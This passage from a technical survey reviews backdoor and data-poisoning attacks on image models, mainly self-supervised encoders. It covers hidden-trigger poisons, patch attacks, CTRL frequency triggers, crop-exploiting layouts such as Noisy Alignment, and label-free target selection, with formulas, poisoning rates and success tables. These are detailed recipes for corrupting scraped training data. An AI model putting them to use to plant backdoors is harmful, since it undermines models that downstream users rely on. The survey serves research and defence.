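Turner and colleagues judged the resulting images to look benign, but Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) say in *Sleeper Agent* that the patches are clearly visible even when partly transparent, and that the attack fails once they are too faint to notice.

### Removing the trigger from the training data

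Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training set altogether. They use feature collision, as in the poison-frogs attack, but the poison collides with an image that carries the trigger. Let $\tilde{s}$ be an image from the source class, the class that the attacker wants misclassified, with the trigger pasted on it. Let $b$ be an ordinary image of the desired class. The poison is

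$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - b\|_\infty \le 16$$

The constraint limits each pixel's change to 16 brightness levels. As with poison frogs, the label is correct, but a classifier trained on frozen embeddings learns nearly what it would have learned if the attacker had added $\tilde{s}$ itself under the wrong label.

One such poison would work only for one source image with the trigger in one place. To cover new images and positions, Saha and colleagues optimise many poisons together. In each round, they draw new source images and paste the trigger on them at random positions. They then pair each poison with a source image close to it in feature space and move the poison a step closer to that image. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics card.

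For the main test, they froze all but the last layer of an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained that layer to separate two classes, with 800 clean images of each. They added 100 poisons, or about 6% of the training data. The trigger was a random pattern of coloured blocks that covered less than 2% of the image. Averaged over ten random pairs of classes, the network classified 98.2% of clean images correctly but only 43.7% of source images with the trigger. A network trained without poisons classified 98.7% of the triggered images correctly, so the errors were not simply due to the patch hiding the object.

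Concealing the trigger cost the attacker very little. The table gives accuracy on triggered source images, where lower figures are better for the attacker:

| Poisons added | BadNets (visible trigger, wrong labels) | Hidden trigger (correct labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

A defence that looks for unusual clusters of embeddings within a class did poorly against these poisons. Saha and colleagues specified which class contained the poisons and allowed the defence to discard 135 images, but it removed none of the 100 poisons for eight of the ten pairs of classes.

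The attack was weaker when it targeted images from every other class instead of one chosen source class. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the network assigned the attacker's desired class to 69% of triggered images in the single-source attack, but only 31% when the same number of poisons had to cover all the other classes. A small set of poisons cannot easily represent such varied triggered images.

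It also depends on the attacker knowing the feature space, and it weakens when training changes that space. In a test with poisons computed at an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one raised accuracy on triggered images from 50% to 65%. Souri and colleagues report that the attack does not work on networks trained from scratch. In the original experiments, random pairs of classes did about as well as hand-picked ones, although Souri and colleagues write that the attack works only on hand-picked pairs.

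*Sleeper Agent* replaces feature collision with the gradient matching of Witches' Brew. It computes the attacker's gradient from many source images with the trigger, whereas Witches' Brew used a single target image. Souri and colleagues also poison the images with the largest training gradients and retrain their substitute network several times while computing the poisons. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (1%) and each pixel changed by at most 16 levels, the attack succeeded on 85% of triggered source images for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With 50 poisons, it succeeded on 25%. In these tests, the attacker knew the network's architecture but not its random starting weights.

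### Altering the test input

With correct labels and hidden triggers, backdoor attacks require much the same of the attacker during training as the poison-frogs attack does. Hidden Trigger and poison frogs both require knowledge of the network's feature space, while Chen's attacker needs no knowledge of the network but must control the labels. The main remaining difference is that a backdoor attacker has to alter the input at test time to add the trigger. Shafahi and colleagues regard this as a weakness that backdoors share with evasion attacks. They give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where an impostor may be unable to alter the input.

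Carlini and Terzis, however, call backdoors "the more potent threat". An attacker can use one backdoor on any number of images, whereas Souri and colleagues note that trigger-free attacks often fail with more than one target image. A backdoor attack also does not require the attacker to have the exact image in advance, as a trigger-free attack does.

Whether a targeted attack or a backdoor attack is more dangerous depends on who supplies the test input. The retailer in the poison-frogs example cannot put a trigger in her competitor's email, so she needs a targeted attack. Someone who stands in front of the camera or can reach the stop sign can add a trigger to the input. Even at a security desk, a guard has little reason to stop a visitor whose trigger is a pair of ordinary reading glasses. Saha and colleagues similarly argue that a trigger has to be easy to apply at test time and needs hiding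 only in the training data.

Pirsiavash's group published the ten random colour patterns that it had used as hidden triggers. In 2021, Saha and colleagues reused them in the first backdoor attack on self-supervised image encoders, pasting them visibly onto the training images. Those images had no labels, so the encoder had to learn the trigger without them.

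## The first self-supervised image backdoor

Supervised backdoors target a class through the labels on the poisoned images, whether those labels are wrong, as in BadNets, or correct. An encoder that learns by comparing views of images uses no labels. An attacker can still publish images with a patch on them, but it isn't obvious what would tie the patch to Rottweilers instead of ambulances, or to any class at all. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, consider backdoors harder to plant in this setting than in supervised training, mainly because the attacker no longer controls the labels.

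### Labels that the model guesses

Semi-supervised learning is a halfway case. The trainer labels a few images, sometimes only 40, and adds tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. During training, the model predicts a label for each unlabelled image, and the trainer's algorithm then treats confident predictions as if they were real labels. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, used this for a targeted attack. The attacker adds the target image $x^*$ to the unlabelled data, together with a series of blends between it and a labelled image $x'$ of the desired class:

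$$x_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

The model first learns the labelled image, at $\alpha = 0$. It then gives the nearest blend the same label, trains on it, and repeats this until the label reaches the target image at $\alpha = 1$. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, seven of eight attacks on FixMatch, one of the most accurate methods of the time, succeeded with about 50 poisons (0.1%). A test on 1,600 models with shortened training gave a success rate of 51%. The attacker has to know one of the labelled images. Without this, half of 48 attacks succeeded, at ten times the poisoning rate. The blends are also easy to find because they lie on a straight line in pixel space.

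Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, later planted a backdoor in the same kind of training by laying a repetitive grid over unlabelled images of the target class. The model predicts the correct label from the object, then trains on the image with that label and learns to associate the grid with it too. With 0.2% of the data poisoned (about 100 images on CIFAR-10), the attack succeeded on more than 80% of test images with the grid for most combinations of dataset and training method. The grid had to cover the whole image because these methods blank out parts of images during training.

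Both attacks depend on the trainer's few labels to connect the poisons with a class. Carlini expected self-supervised learning to be similarly vulnerable. In the same month, May 2021, Saha and colleagues published an attack that works without labels in pretraining.

### Four steps

The attack needs no optimisation and no substitute network:

1. The attacker collects pictures of the desired class, pastes the trigger at a random place on each one, and publishes them.
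2. The trainer scrapes these pictures along with many others and pretrains an encoder on them without labels.
3. Someone who uses the encoder trains a linear probe on clean, labelled images.
4. The attacker pastes the trigger on a picture of something else, and the probe assigns it to the desired class.

In the third step, none of the probe's training images contains the trigger, so the probe cannot learn anything about it. Any connection between the trigger and the class must already exist in the encoder.

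The attack requires the encoder to represent the trigger in the same direction as the target class, and strongly enough to outweigh the object in the picture. Suppose the encoder produces one number for dog features and one for ship features, so that clean dogs lie at $(1, 0)$ and clean ships at $(0, 1)$, and the probe picks the class with the larger number. If the trigger adds 1.5 to the dog number, a triggered ship moves to $(1.5, 1)$ and is classified as a dog. If it adds only 0.6, the ship moves to $(0.6, 1)$ and is still classified as a ship. If the encoder instead represents the trigger with a separate third number, that number is zero for every clean image, so a probe trained on clean images doesn't learn to use it and still classifies the triggered ship as a ship.

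### Why an encoder might learn the connection

Saha and colleagues offer a two-part hypothesis. First, they suggest that the trigger makes views easy to match. One crop of a dog photograph may show the head and another the tail, but the trigger patch looks nearly the same wherever it appears, so an encoder can lower its loss by learning to detect the patch.

This advantage is easy to estimate for MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo and one of the methods they attacked. For each view, the encoder must pick out its partner from among 65,536 negative examples. If all the candidates look equally similar, the loss is $\log 65{,}537$, or about 11.1. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only about 330 of the negatives come from poisoned images. An encoder that could only detect the patch would still reduce the loss to about 5.8 whenever both views contain it.

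The second part of the hypothesis is that the encoder learns the trigger as part of the target class's usual context, because the trigger appears only with that class. At test time, the trigger then pulls an image's embedding towards that class even if the image shows something else.

Saha and colleagues looked for this pull by projecting the embeddings of 500 clean and 50 triggered test images from ten classes onto a plane. With a clean encoder, the triggered images were scattered almost evenly among the classes. With a backdoored one, they lay close to the clean images of the desired class. The plot confirms that the trigger and the class ended up together in feature space, but it doesn't show why. The estimate for MoCo v2 can't fully explain it either, since BYOL has no negative examples and was the most vulnerable method.

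### Measuring a partial success

The main experiments used ImageNet-100, a random subset of 100 ImageNet classes with about 127,000 training images. Saha and colleagues poisoned half the images of one class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the data, by adding one of the colour patches from the Hidden Trigger attack. The patch measured 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), who followed the same set-up in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, report that the patch always had a margin of 25% of the image on every side. This makes a random crop less likely to miss it.

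Saha and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned data, then trained a linear probe on 1% of the labelled images, roughly 13 per class, none of them poisoned. They pasted the trigger on all 5,000 validation images and counted the false positives, meaning images from other classes that the probe assigned to the desired class. They repeated this for ten pairs of class and trigger.

Besides MoCo v2 and BYOL, they attacked MSF, which extends BYOL by also pulling each view towards the nearest neighbours of its partner. They also tested three methods that do not pull views together. Jigsaw trains a network to predict how shuffled image tiles were arranged, RotNet trains it to predict how far an image has been rotated, and masked autoencoders fill in hidden patches.

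Only 4,950 of the validation images come from other classes, so this is the highest possible number of false positives. The table gives averages over the ten pairs, all on images with the trigger:

| Method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate (share of 4,950 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
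| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| Masked autoencoder (all layers fine-tuned) | 13 | 82 | 2% |

The rise from 15 to 1,442 false positives is large, and the attack did not reduce accuracy on clean images for any of the first three methods. But even with BYOL, 71% of triggered images from other classes were not classified as the target class. Supervised backdoors with a comparable number of poisoned images often succeed on most triggered images.

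Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, suggest why this happens. The poisoned images let the encoder connect the trigger with the target class, but none of them shows the trigger on an object from another class, such as a panda, so training doesn't teach the encoder to ignore the panda. In the toy example, the trigger moves the ship towards the dogs, but not always far enough. BadNets avoids this problem by training on ships that carry the trigger and are relabelled as dogs.

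The success rate also varied widely among the ten pairs, from 6% (vacuum cleaner) to 74% (gas mask) for BYOL, from 2% to 30% for MoCo v2, and from 0.3% to 51% for MSF. Saha and colleagues tested each trigger with only one class, so these differences could be due to the class, the trigger, or both.

Some attacks that failed to produce the attacker's chosen class still made the classifier less accurate on triggered images. When the target was Rottweiler, only 14 triggered images were misclassified as Rottweilers under MSF. Yet the probe's accuracy on triggered images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for a clean encoder, a difference of about 750 images. The backdoored encoder had evidently become sensitive to the trigger without mapping triggered images close to Rottweilers.

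The attack succeeded more often when the probe was trained on more labelled data. When Saha and colleagues used 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average success rate rose to 12% for MoCo v2, 38% for BYOL and 30% for MSF. In the first version of the paper, where they had poisoned every image of the target class and tested five pairs, a MoCo v2 probe trained on all the labels produced 2,383 false positives, compared with 1,058 for one trained on 1%. A more accurate probe follows the encoder's feature space more closely, including the flaw that the poisoning put there.

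### Repeating the attack

The published success rates depend on details of the pretraining. Tejankar and colleagues repeated the attack with the same ten pairs and the same poisoning rate and got success rates about 50% higher, 14% for MoCo v2 and 42% for BYOL. They also attacked a vision transformer trained with MoCo v3, a later version of the method, and succeeded on 35% of images with half the class poisoned and 51% with the whole class poisoned. Pasting the trigger five times on each poisoned image instead of once, so that it covered about a quarter of the picture, raised the 35% success rate only to 40%.

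In the original experiments, the probe's task used the same classes as the pretraining data, which is unusual in practice. Tejankar and colleagues therefore chose a desired class from Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of food, and added 700 poisoned pictures of that food to ImageNet-100. After pretraining with BYOL, they trained a probe to classify the foods. The backdoor still worked. On average, the probe mistook 3,127 of the 5,000 validation images of other foods (63%) for the desired class, compared with 28 for a clean encoder. This is higher than their result for BYOL on ImageNet-100, possibly because nearly all the encoder's examples of the food carried the trigger, whereas half the pictures of the desired class in the main experiment were clean.

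The attack has worked less well on other data. Dai and colleagues compared six poisoning attacks on self-supervised encoders in one framework and found that this attack's success depended heavily on image resolution.

### Methods that do not compare views

Saha and colleagues had predicted that Jigsaw and RotNet would resist the attack, because neither method rewards an encoder for giving two views of an image similar embeddings. The false positives support this prediction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since with 1% of the labels these encoders were only about 20% accurate on clean images, compared with 50% to 60% for the other three. A weak encoder might fail to learn the trigger because it learns little overall. But with 10% of the labels, Jigsaw reached 35% and RotNet 41%, and false positives stayed at the clean level.

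The backdoor still lowered RotNet's accuracy on triggered images. With 10% of the labels, accuracy on these images was 34.6% for the clean encoder and 26.6% for the backdoored one, but the errors did not favour the attacker's target class.

Masked autoencoders were both resistant and accurate, classifying 64% of clean images correctly, more than any other method. Saha and colleagues saw two possible reasons for the low number of false positives. The first is that masked autoencoders are not trained to produce similar representations for different views of an image. The second is that the researchers fine-tuned only these encoders, because a linear probe on 1% of the labels worked badly with them. Fine-tuning on clean images could have erased a backdoor that a frozen encoder would have kept.

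Tejankar and colleagues later made most of the missing comparison. They pretrained a vision transformer on poisoned data with MoCo v3, which compares views of an image, and fine-tuning it reduced the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 686. A fine-tuned masked autoencoder with the same architecture averaged 98, a seventh as many. The two averages cover different numbers of classes (ten and four), so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that the training task accounts for much of the masked autoencoder's resistance.

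### One view or both

Saha and colleagues explained their attack differently in the original version of the paper, where they attributed it to random cropping. One crop of a poisoned photograph might contain the dog and the trigger, and the other only the dog. Training pulls the two crops' embeddings together, so the encoder would learn to treat the trigger and the dog as equivalent.

By the final version, they had tested and dropped this idea. In a control experiment with MoCo v2, they took one view of each poisoned image from the copy with the trigger and the other from the copy without it. If the attack worked through pairs with the trigger in only one view, it should have survived. Instead, false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 for a clean encoder.

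The control removes only the pairs in which both views show the trigger. It gives the encoder more pairs in which exactly one view does, the kind that was supposed to cause the backdoor, so its effect did not come from making those pairs rare. Suppose a random crop contains the trigger 70% of the time. In the ordinary attack, both views show the trigger in 49% of pairs and exactly one view does in 42%. In the control, both views never show it and exactly one does in 70% of pairs.

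Single-view pairs may work against the attacker, because the encoder can best match a dog with a patch to the same dog without one by ignoring the patch. Saha and colleagues anticipated something like this and ran a second control. They kept the single-view poisons and added an equal number of poisons from random classes with the trigger in both views, so that detecting it would help the encoder match the views. This produced 47 false positives, but the result is harder to interpret because the extra poisons also trained the encoder to associate the trigger with every class.

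The first control is good evidence that the trigger must be able to appear in both views, at least for MoCo v2 and a patch pasted onto an ordinary photograph. It doesn't establish the rest of the hypothesis, that the encoder treats the trigger as context for the class. Later attacks returned to cropping, using specially composed pictures.

### Fewer poisons and more classes

The attack weakened quickly as the number of poisons fell. With MoCo v2, poisoning all 1,300 or so images of the class (1% of the data) gave 1,683 false positives, or 34%. Halving the number of poisons cut this to 461, or 9%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder, and Saha and colleagues list the failure at very low rates as a limitation. Using fewer poisons also left more clean images of the class in the training data. At 1%, every image of the class carried the trigger. The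 drop from 34% to 9% may be partly due to the clean half of the class, from which the encoder could learn to recognise the class without the trigger.

Saha and colleagues also attacked the full ImageNet dataset. They poisoned every Rottweiler image, again about 1,300 pictures but now only 0.1% of the data. The MoCo v2 probe classified 1,013 of the 50,000 triggered validation images as Rottweilers, a success rate of only 2%, compared with 52 images for a clean encoder. In the first version of the paper, an attack on ImageNet-100 with the same class, trigger and number of poisons had succeeded on 43% of the images.

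Part of the difference comes from competition between similar classes. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and the five classes with the most false positives were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. The trigger moved images into the region of feature space that dogs occupy, but the probe divided those images among the breeds. An attacker who only needs an image to be classified as some kind of dog would count these as successes.

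This led Saha and colleagues to try a whole group of classes. They put the trigger on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to jaguars, again poisoning 0.1% of the data. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538, tabby with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The false positives for these three classes amount to about 5% of the validation images. The effect was modest, but the attacker could push images towards a general concept by poisoning only a tenth of each of several classes.

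An untargeted version was weaker still. Saha and colleagues pasted the trigger on about 6,500 random images (5% of ImageNet-100) from all classes, aiming only to make the probe fail when the trigger appeared. Averaged over five triggers, accuracy on triggered images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. Most of that difference came from one trigger, which cut accuracy by 16 points, while another had no effect. The targeted attack had reduced accuracy on triggered images to 31.8% with only 1,300 poisons, a fifth as many. Saha and colleagues attribute the weak result to the encoder having no single class to associate with the trigger, which fits their explanation of the targeted attack.

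### What the attacker needs

This attack requires the least technical knowledge of any attack on image models up to this point. The attacker can make the poisoned images with an image editor, without knowing the architecture, the training method or its settings, and without computing anything from a substitute network. The trigger is visible in the poisoned images, so the attacker relies on the trainer having too many pictures to inspect.

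Without labels, the attacker needs a supply of pictures of the desired class, because there is no other way to link the trigger to that class during the encoder's training. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption for their later attack and say that earlier work does too. Carlini and Terzis, who attacked training on images and captions at about the same time, could instead write the class name into the caption. The attacker must also guess which classes people will later want to recognise. A trigger that moves images towards Rottweilers is of little use if the probe's task has no dogs in it.

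The attacker also has to get enough of the pictures into the training set. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred might be enough in a much larger collection, and that several attackers could pool their efforts on a site that scrapers visit, but they did not test this. They controlled half of the training images of the target class in their main experiment, and every picture of a Rottweiler in the attack on full ImageNet. By contrast, someone who posted 650 pictures of dogs on the web would be adding them to millions of clean ones.

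## Later self-supervised backdoors and why they work

A random crop can miss Saha and colleagues' patch or cut through it, and the encoder learns little about the trigger from that view. Later attackers designed triggers that cropping cannot remove, and images laid out so that cropping helps the attack. Published success rates rose sharply, but most of the figures cannot be compared across papers because datasets, image sizes and training differ too much.

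### Patterns that survive cropping

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) spreads the trigger over the whole image. An image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, much as a sound is a sum of tones. The paper's attack, CTRL, strengthens a few fine wave patterns in the colour information and leaves the brightness alone, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. This adds a faint texture that repeats across the picture, so nearly every crop contains it.

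Otherwise the attacker works as before, adding the trigger to unlabelled images of the desired class without knowing the encoder or the training method. At test time the attacker can use a stronger version of the trigger, because only the training images have to look normal.

Li and colleagues compared CTRL with the patch attack at a poisoning rate of 1%. They trained encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL without the slowly updated copy. The ranges cover the three methods:

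| Dataset | Poisoned images | Success rate, patch (Saha and colleagues) | Success rate, CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | 33–53% | 62–85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 of 50,000 | 4–6% | 42–84% |
| ImageNet-100, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,300 of 130,000 | 6–10% | 20–39% |

These are shares of all triggered test images, including those that already belong to the desired class, so a rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, or 1% on the other two datasets, means the attack had no effect. The same poisoning rate also covers very different shares of the desired class. Poisoning 1% of the data means poisoning 500 images on CIFAR-10, a tenth of a class, but about as many images as a whole class on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

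Another test supports the idea that cropping weakens patches. When Li and colleagues always pasted the patch in the lower right corner, where crops often miss it, the attack's success rate fell to chance on all three datasets.

The paper's headline success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 requires a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the poisoned images. When the two are equally strong, the rate is 36% in the same series of tests, but 67% in another table for what seems to be the same setting. The choice of network also mattered more than the paper suggests, with success rates ranging from 85% on a ResNet-18 down to 38% on ShuffleNet, a small network for mobile devices. With 250 poisoned images instead of 500, the attack succeeded on close to half of the test images.

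Chen and colleagues compared several of these attacks in 2025 and could barely get CTRL to work. On ImageNet-100, with about 650 poisoned images, it succeeded on 0.1% to 4.7% of test images, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 11% to 22%, although they used five times as many poisoned images as Li and colleagues had. Much of the difference came from blurring. Li and colleagues had trained with random crops, flips and colour changes, while Chen and colleagues also blurred the views, as many contrastive methods do. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it can wipe out a finely patterned trigger that survives cropping. When Chen and colleagues removed the blurring, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to between 40% and 81%.

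BLTO, an attack by Sun and colleagues (2023), trains a generative network to produce a trigger suited to each image. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded about 99% of the time, but the same triggers also succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on unpoisoned encoders. The triggers worked mostly by adding features of the target class to the test image, as adversarial examples do, and the poisoning accounted only for the rest. A backdoor's success rate therefore means little without the success rate of the same triggers on a clean encoder.

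### Pictures composed for cropping

PoisonedEncoder, by Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), is a targeted attack that exploits cropping. The attacker combines the target image with a picture of the desired class in one poisoned image. Whenever one crop falls on the target image and the other on the picture beside it, training pulls the two crops' embeddings together. Li and colleagues measured chance-level success rates for this attack, but they scored it on arbitrary test images. PoisonedEncoder targets only images the attacker chose in advance, so their test does little to measure how well it works on those images.

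CorruptEncoder (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to backdoors. Each poisoned image has an object from the target class in one part and the trigger in another, at positions calculated to maximize the chance that one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger.

Chen and colleagues took this further with Noisy Alignment. They began with BadEncoder, an attack in which the attacker retrains the encoder directly. Let $\tilde{s}$ be an unrelated picture with the trigger on it, and $r$ a clean picture of the desired class. Besides keeping the encoder useful on clean images, the attacker minimises

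$$1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(f(\tilde{s}),\, f(r)\big)$$

Split the embedding $f(\tilde{s})$ into a part of length $a$ in the direction of $f(r)$ and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it. For positive $a$, the similarity is then

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

The attacker can increase this similarity by raising $a$, which strengthens the features of the desired class, or by lowering $b$, which suppresses all other features. In the encoder with one number for dog features and one for ship features, a weak trigger that adds 0.6 to the dog number leaves a triggered ship at $(0.6, 1)$. Its similarity to the dog direction is 0.51, and the probe still classifies it as a ship. If training also cuts the ship number to 0.2, the similarity rises to 0.95 and the probe classifies the picture as a dog. With the ship number still at 1, the dog number would have to reach 3 for the same similarity.

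Noisy Alignment aims to suppress a picture's features other than the trigger, using poisoned images alone. Each poisoned image places a clean picture of the target class beside an unrelated picture with the trigger on it. If one crop falls inside each half, the encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to, say, a dog and a triggered panda. It can do this across many such images only by relying on the trigger, which is always the same, and ignoring everything else in the triggered pictures.

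The attacker cannot control the crops, but can choose the layout that makes useful pairs most common. For square crops with side $s$, Chen and colleagues maximise

$$\frac{1}{S - e}\int_{e}^{S} p_1(s)\, p_2(s)\, p_3(s)\, ds$$

where $e$ is the side of the trigger and $S$ that of the largest crop. The three factors are the probability that one crop contains the whole trigger and stays within the unrelated picture, the probability that the other stays within the clean picture, and the probability that the two crops do not overlap. The last condition keeps the encoder from matching the crops by pixels that they share. The best layout turns out to be simple. The two pictures touch, no border surrounds them, and the trigger is in the centre of its picture.

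Suppose the two pictures are side by side and each measures 100 × 100 pixels, the trigger 50 × 50 and the crops 70 × 70. A crop's left edge can then lie anywhere in a range of 130 pixels and its top edge anywhere in a range of 30. A crop stays within the clean picture if its left edge falls in a particular 30-pixel range, which has a probability of 30/130, or 23%. A crop that stays within the other picture and contains a centred trigger can move over only 20 pixels in each direction, so its probability is (20 × 20)/(130 × 30), or about 10%. Counting either order, 4.7% of pairs have one crop of each kind. A gap of 20 pixels between the pictures would lower this to 3.6%. If the trigger were in a corner of its picture, only one crop position would contain the whole trigger and stay within the picture, so the probability would be practically zero.

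Chen and colleagues ran the main attacks on ImageNet-100 with the same number of poisoned images, about 650 or 0.5% of the data. The table gives the share of triggered images that the probe assigned to the desired class:

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Saha and colleagues) | 51% | 70% | 51% | 34% |
| CTRL | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder, improved version | 55% | 20% | 26% | 42% |
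| Noisy Alignment | 85% | 71% | 97% | 65% |
| BadEncoder (attacker trains the encoder) | 97% | 98% | 94% | 95% |

Noisy Alignment did slightly better than BadEncoder with SimSiam but hardly improved on the plain patch with BYOL. The patch's success rates are far above the 9% for MoCo v2 and 29% for BYOL that Saha and colleagues measured with the same number of poisoned images. Chen and colleagues trained their encoders for longer, and their probes were more accurate on clean images, which probably explains part of the gap. Comparing their 85% with the original 9% would greatly exaggerate the new layout's effect.

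On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded on 73% to 86% of images and the patch on 40% to 69%. These tests used about 2,500 poisoned images. The paper gives the rate as 0.5%, but 2,500 is 5% of the 50,000 training images and half of a class. On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment succeeded on more than 50% of images at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or about 250 images. It also worked when the probe used a separate set of ImageNet classes that were absent from the pretraining data, with success rates of 77% for MoCo v2 and 84% for SimSiam.

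An attack's measured success rate also depends on when during training it is measured. In three trials on ImageNet-100, CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often declined. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training, which spreads embeddings more evenly, weakens the association between the trigger and the class. They report results at the end of training, and reporting the peak instead would make the same attack look stronger.

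### Choosing pictures without labels

All these attackers need images that they know belong to the target class. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who distributes an unofficial copy of an existing dataset, such as a collection of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells. This attacker can alter any image but lacks the expertise to tell what it shows. To link the trigger to one class, the attacker must therefore find a group of images that belong together.

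One way to find pictures of the same class is to compute embeddings with a public encoder and group them with K-means, a standard clustering method. Wang and colleagues chose the smallest cluster with enough pictures, because smaller clusters tended to be purer. But the result depended on K-means's random starting point, and in some runs on CIFAR-10 the largest class made up only about 20% of the chosen pictures.

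Their second method avoids this randomness. For each picture $x$, it takes the $M$ pictures with the most similar embeddings as a candidate set $P_x$ and the next $M$ as a comparison set $N_x$, and computes

$$\sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\ -\ \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

The attacker poisons the candidate set with the highest score. Suppose $M = 2$ and the four nearest pictures have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is $(0.9 + 0.8) - (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.2$. Similarities of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 give only 0.04, although the pictures are closer together. A high score therefore indicates a tight group that is well separated from other pictures, which is more likely to be a complete class than part of a larger cluster.

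On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.6% of the pretraining images, or roughly 700. With SimCLR, the attack's success depended strongly on how many of the chosen pictures came from one class:

| Method of choosing pictures | Share from the most common class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 1% |
| Similarity within the group only | 39% | 2% |
| Distance from other pictures only | 44% | 3% |
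| K-means | 94% | 40% |
| Full score | 99.7% | 74% |

An attacker who knew the labels and poisoned the class found using the full score reached 75%, so lacking labels made almost no difference on this dataset. However, an attacker without labels cannot choose the target class, and Wang and colleagues counted success for whichever class received the most triggered images.

The full score also worked with MoCo v2 (50%), BYOL (72%) and two methods developed for vision transformers, MoCo v3 (70%) and DINO (55%). DINO, like BYOL, trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. DINO's result is less informative than the others because its encoder classified only 44% of clean images correctly.

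On CIFAR-10 the poisoning rate was ten times as high, at 6%, or about 2,700 images. With SimCLR, the full score gave 88%, compared with 95% for an attacker who knew the labels. K-means gave 99%, but that run started from one of its good clusterings.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Saha and colleagues' attack on a different task, using encoders pretrained on ImageNet-100 and probes trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger lowered accuracy from 68% to 46% with their method and from 69% to 48% with Saha and colleagues' attack. Knowing the class gave the attacker no advantage in lowering accuracy.

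### Clusters instead of classes

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that never receive labels, even after pretraining. Contrastive clustering trains an encoder with a second output that gives each image's probability of belonging to each of $K$ clusters. One loss matches two views of an image, as in SimCLR. A second loss matches clusters across the two sets of views, so that images assigned to a cluster under one set are also assigned to it under the other.

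The attack again pastes coloured patches on training images. Zhou and colleagues argue that the two losses reinforce each other. The first gives images with the same patch similar embeddings, which lead to similar cluster assignments, and the second then stabilises these assignments. They did not test the losses separately, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

In the main experiments, each class had its own patch during training, and each test image received the patch of another class. With 10% of the images poisoned, clustering accuracy changed as follows:

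| Dataset | Poisoned images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 1,300 of 13,000 | 88% | 73% |
| STL-10 | 1,300 of 13,000 | 77% | 10% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 1,950 of 19,500 | 25% | 10% |

The patches alone lowered the accuracy of clean models by at most half a percentage point. On ImageNet-Dogs, which contains 15 breeds, poisoning also reduced accuracy on clean images from 37% to 25%, a drop that a trainer with some labelled images might have noticed.

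Zhou and colleagues report how much accuracy fell, but not what share of images moved to a cluster the attacker chose. They also did not run Saha and colleagues' attack, so their results don't show which attack is stronger. Their poisoning rates, from 5% to 20%, are well above those in the attacks on encoders. Although their attacker is supposed to have no labels, the experiments used the true classes to decide which image got which patch. An attacker could perhaps replace the labels with a selection method like Wang and colleagues', but each group would then include more images from other classes.

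Their comparison of triggers also casts doubt on fine patterns. On ImageNet-10, a trigger in the image's frequencies lowered accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 15 for the patch. A 60 × 60 patch did less damage than a 50 × 50 one, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that an oversized patch interferes with the picture's content instead of serving as a compact cue.

### An attacker who trains the encoder

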